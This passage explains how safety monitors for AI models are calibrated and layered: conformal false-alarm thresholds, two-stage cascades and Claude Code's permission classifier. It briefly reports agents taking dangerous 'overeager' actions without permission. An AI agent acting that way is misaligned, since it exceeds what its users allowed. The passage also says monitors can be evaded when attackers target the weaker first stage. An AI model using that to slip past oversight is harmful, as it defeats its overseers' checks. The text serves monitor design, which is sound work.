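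Both versions require labelled calibration data exchangeable with the live data, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. Gao adds that the second version also needs independent cases, so ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten cases. The guarantee doesn't cover traffic that has changed since calibration. On AgentDojo, Gao set thresholds to keep the false-alarm rate within 10% with 95% confidence, but three monitors had rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. For the main monitor, chance alone would produce a rate that high less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases almost certainly differed from the calibration cases.

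The same method can instead limit the share of unsafe sequences missed. With 100 unsafe sequences and a limit of 10%, the first version uses the highest threshold that misses at most nine. A single threshold can't guarantee limits on both misses and false alarms, because if the scores of safe and unsafe sequences overlap too much, any threshold that misses few unsafe sequences will raise many false alarms.

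How useful the guarantee is therefore depends on the quality of the score. Schirmer and colleagues used a classifier trained to spot harm token by token to score the FineHarm dataset, and Llama Guard to score conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, reports that with a false-alarm limit of 20%, the monitor caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs on FineHarm and 32% on the conversations. A more complicated monitor that tracks the history of scores caught 54% on the conversations, but it raised its alarms later, on average after 55% of the conversation instead of 26%.

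A base model's verdict score could replace those classifiers without any change to the method. The limit on false alarms would hold under the same conditions even if the score were badly calibrated, though a poor score would catch very little.

### Two-stage monitors

A second, stronger check allows a filter to use a low threshold without flagging thousands of harmless messages. The first stage reads every message and passes only suspicious ones to the second, which decides. In 2025 work at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the average cost of a harmless message as

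cost = C₁ + f × C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless messages that reach the second. If the first stage costs 1, the second 50 and f is 5%, the average is 3.5 instead of 50.

In the earlier example, 100 of a million messages are harmful. Suppose the first stage catches 98 of them and escalates 5% of the harmless messages. If the second stage catches 90 of the 98 and flags 1% of the harmless messages it receives, the two-stage filter raises 90 true alarms and 500 false ones. Its precision is 15%, compared with 0.9% for the single filter. The second stage's 1% false alarm rate has to hold on messages that already look suspicious, so its threshold should be set using escalated harmless messages rather than ordinary traffic.

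Cunningham and Peng's team used this two-stage design to detect requests for help with biological weapons. The first stages they tried included probes on the chatbot's activations and a copy of the model with one retrained layer. The second stage was a classifier based on the full model. The best combinations cut computation by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss in performance, and some did slightly better than the second-stage classifier alone. They think this is because the two stages make different mistakes, so the first removes harmless messages that the second would have flagged.

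*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a later version that was tested on production traffic for a month. The system escalated about 5.5% of traffic to its second stage and flagged 0.05%. Its final score combines the scores of both stages, so the first stage's evidence still counts after escalation.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds. A probe score outside the thresholds determines the verdict, and a score between them sends the input to a prompted model, which uses more compute. With verdict scores, a team might pass everything below −3, flag everything above 3 and escalate the rest. It could also escalate inputs whose readings were discarded for low verdict mass.

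The permission classifier in Claude Code is the closest of these systems to verdict scoring. Its first stage uses the instruction-tuned Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether to block, answering yes or no in a single token. The model is instructed to block when in doubt. If it answers yes, the same model rereads the text and reasons before deciding. The two stages' prompts differ only in the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the first's computation.

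| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses, to 17% of real overeager actions, meaning dangerous steps the agent took without proper permission. Anthropic had only 52 of these actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

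A two-stage monitor misses any attack that its first stage passes, because the stronger second-stage model never checks it. Cunningham and Peng's team warn that attackers may find the weaker first-stage model easier to fool. Their red-team prompts came from people attacking other systems, so their results don't measure this risk. Sending a random 1% of passed messages to the second stage would find only about 1% of the missed attacks. Sending it every message from users who have already triggered an alarm should find more, because people trying to get past a filter usually fail a few times first.
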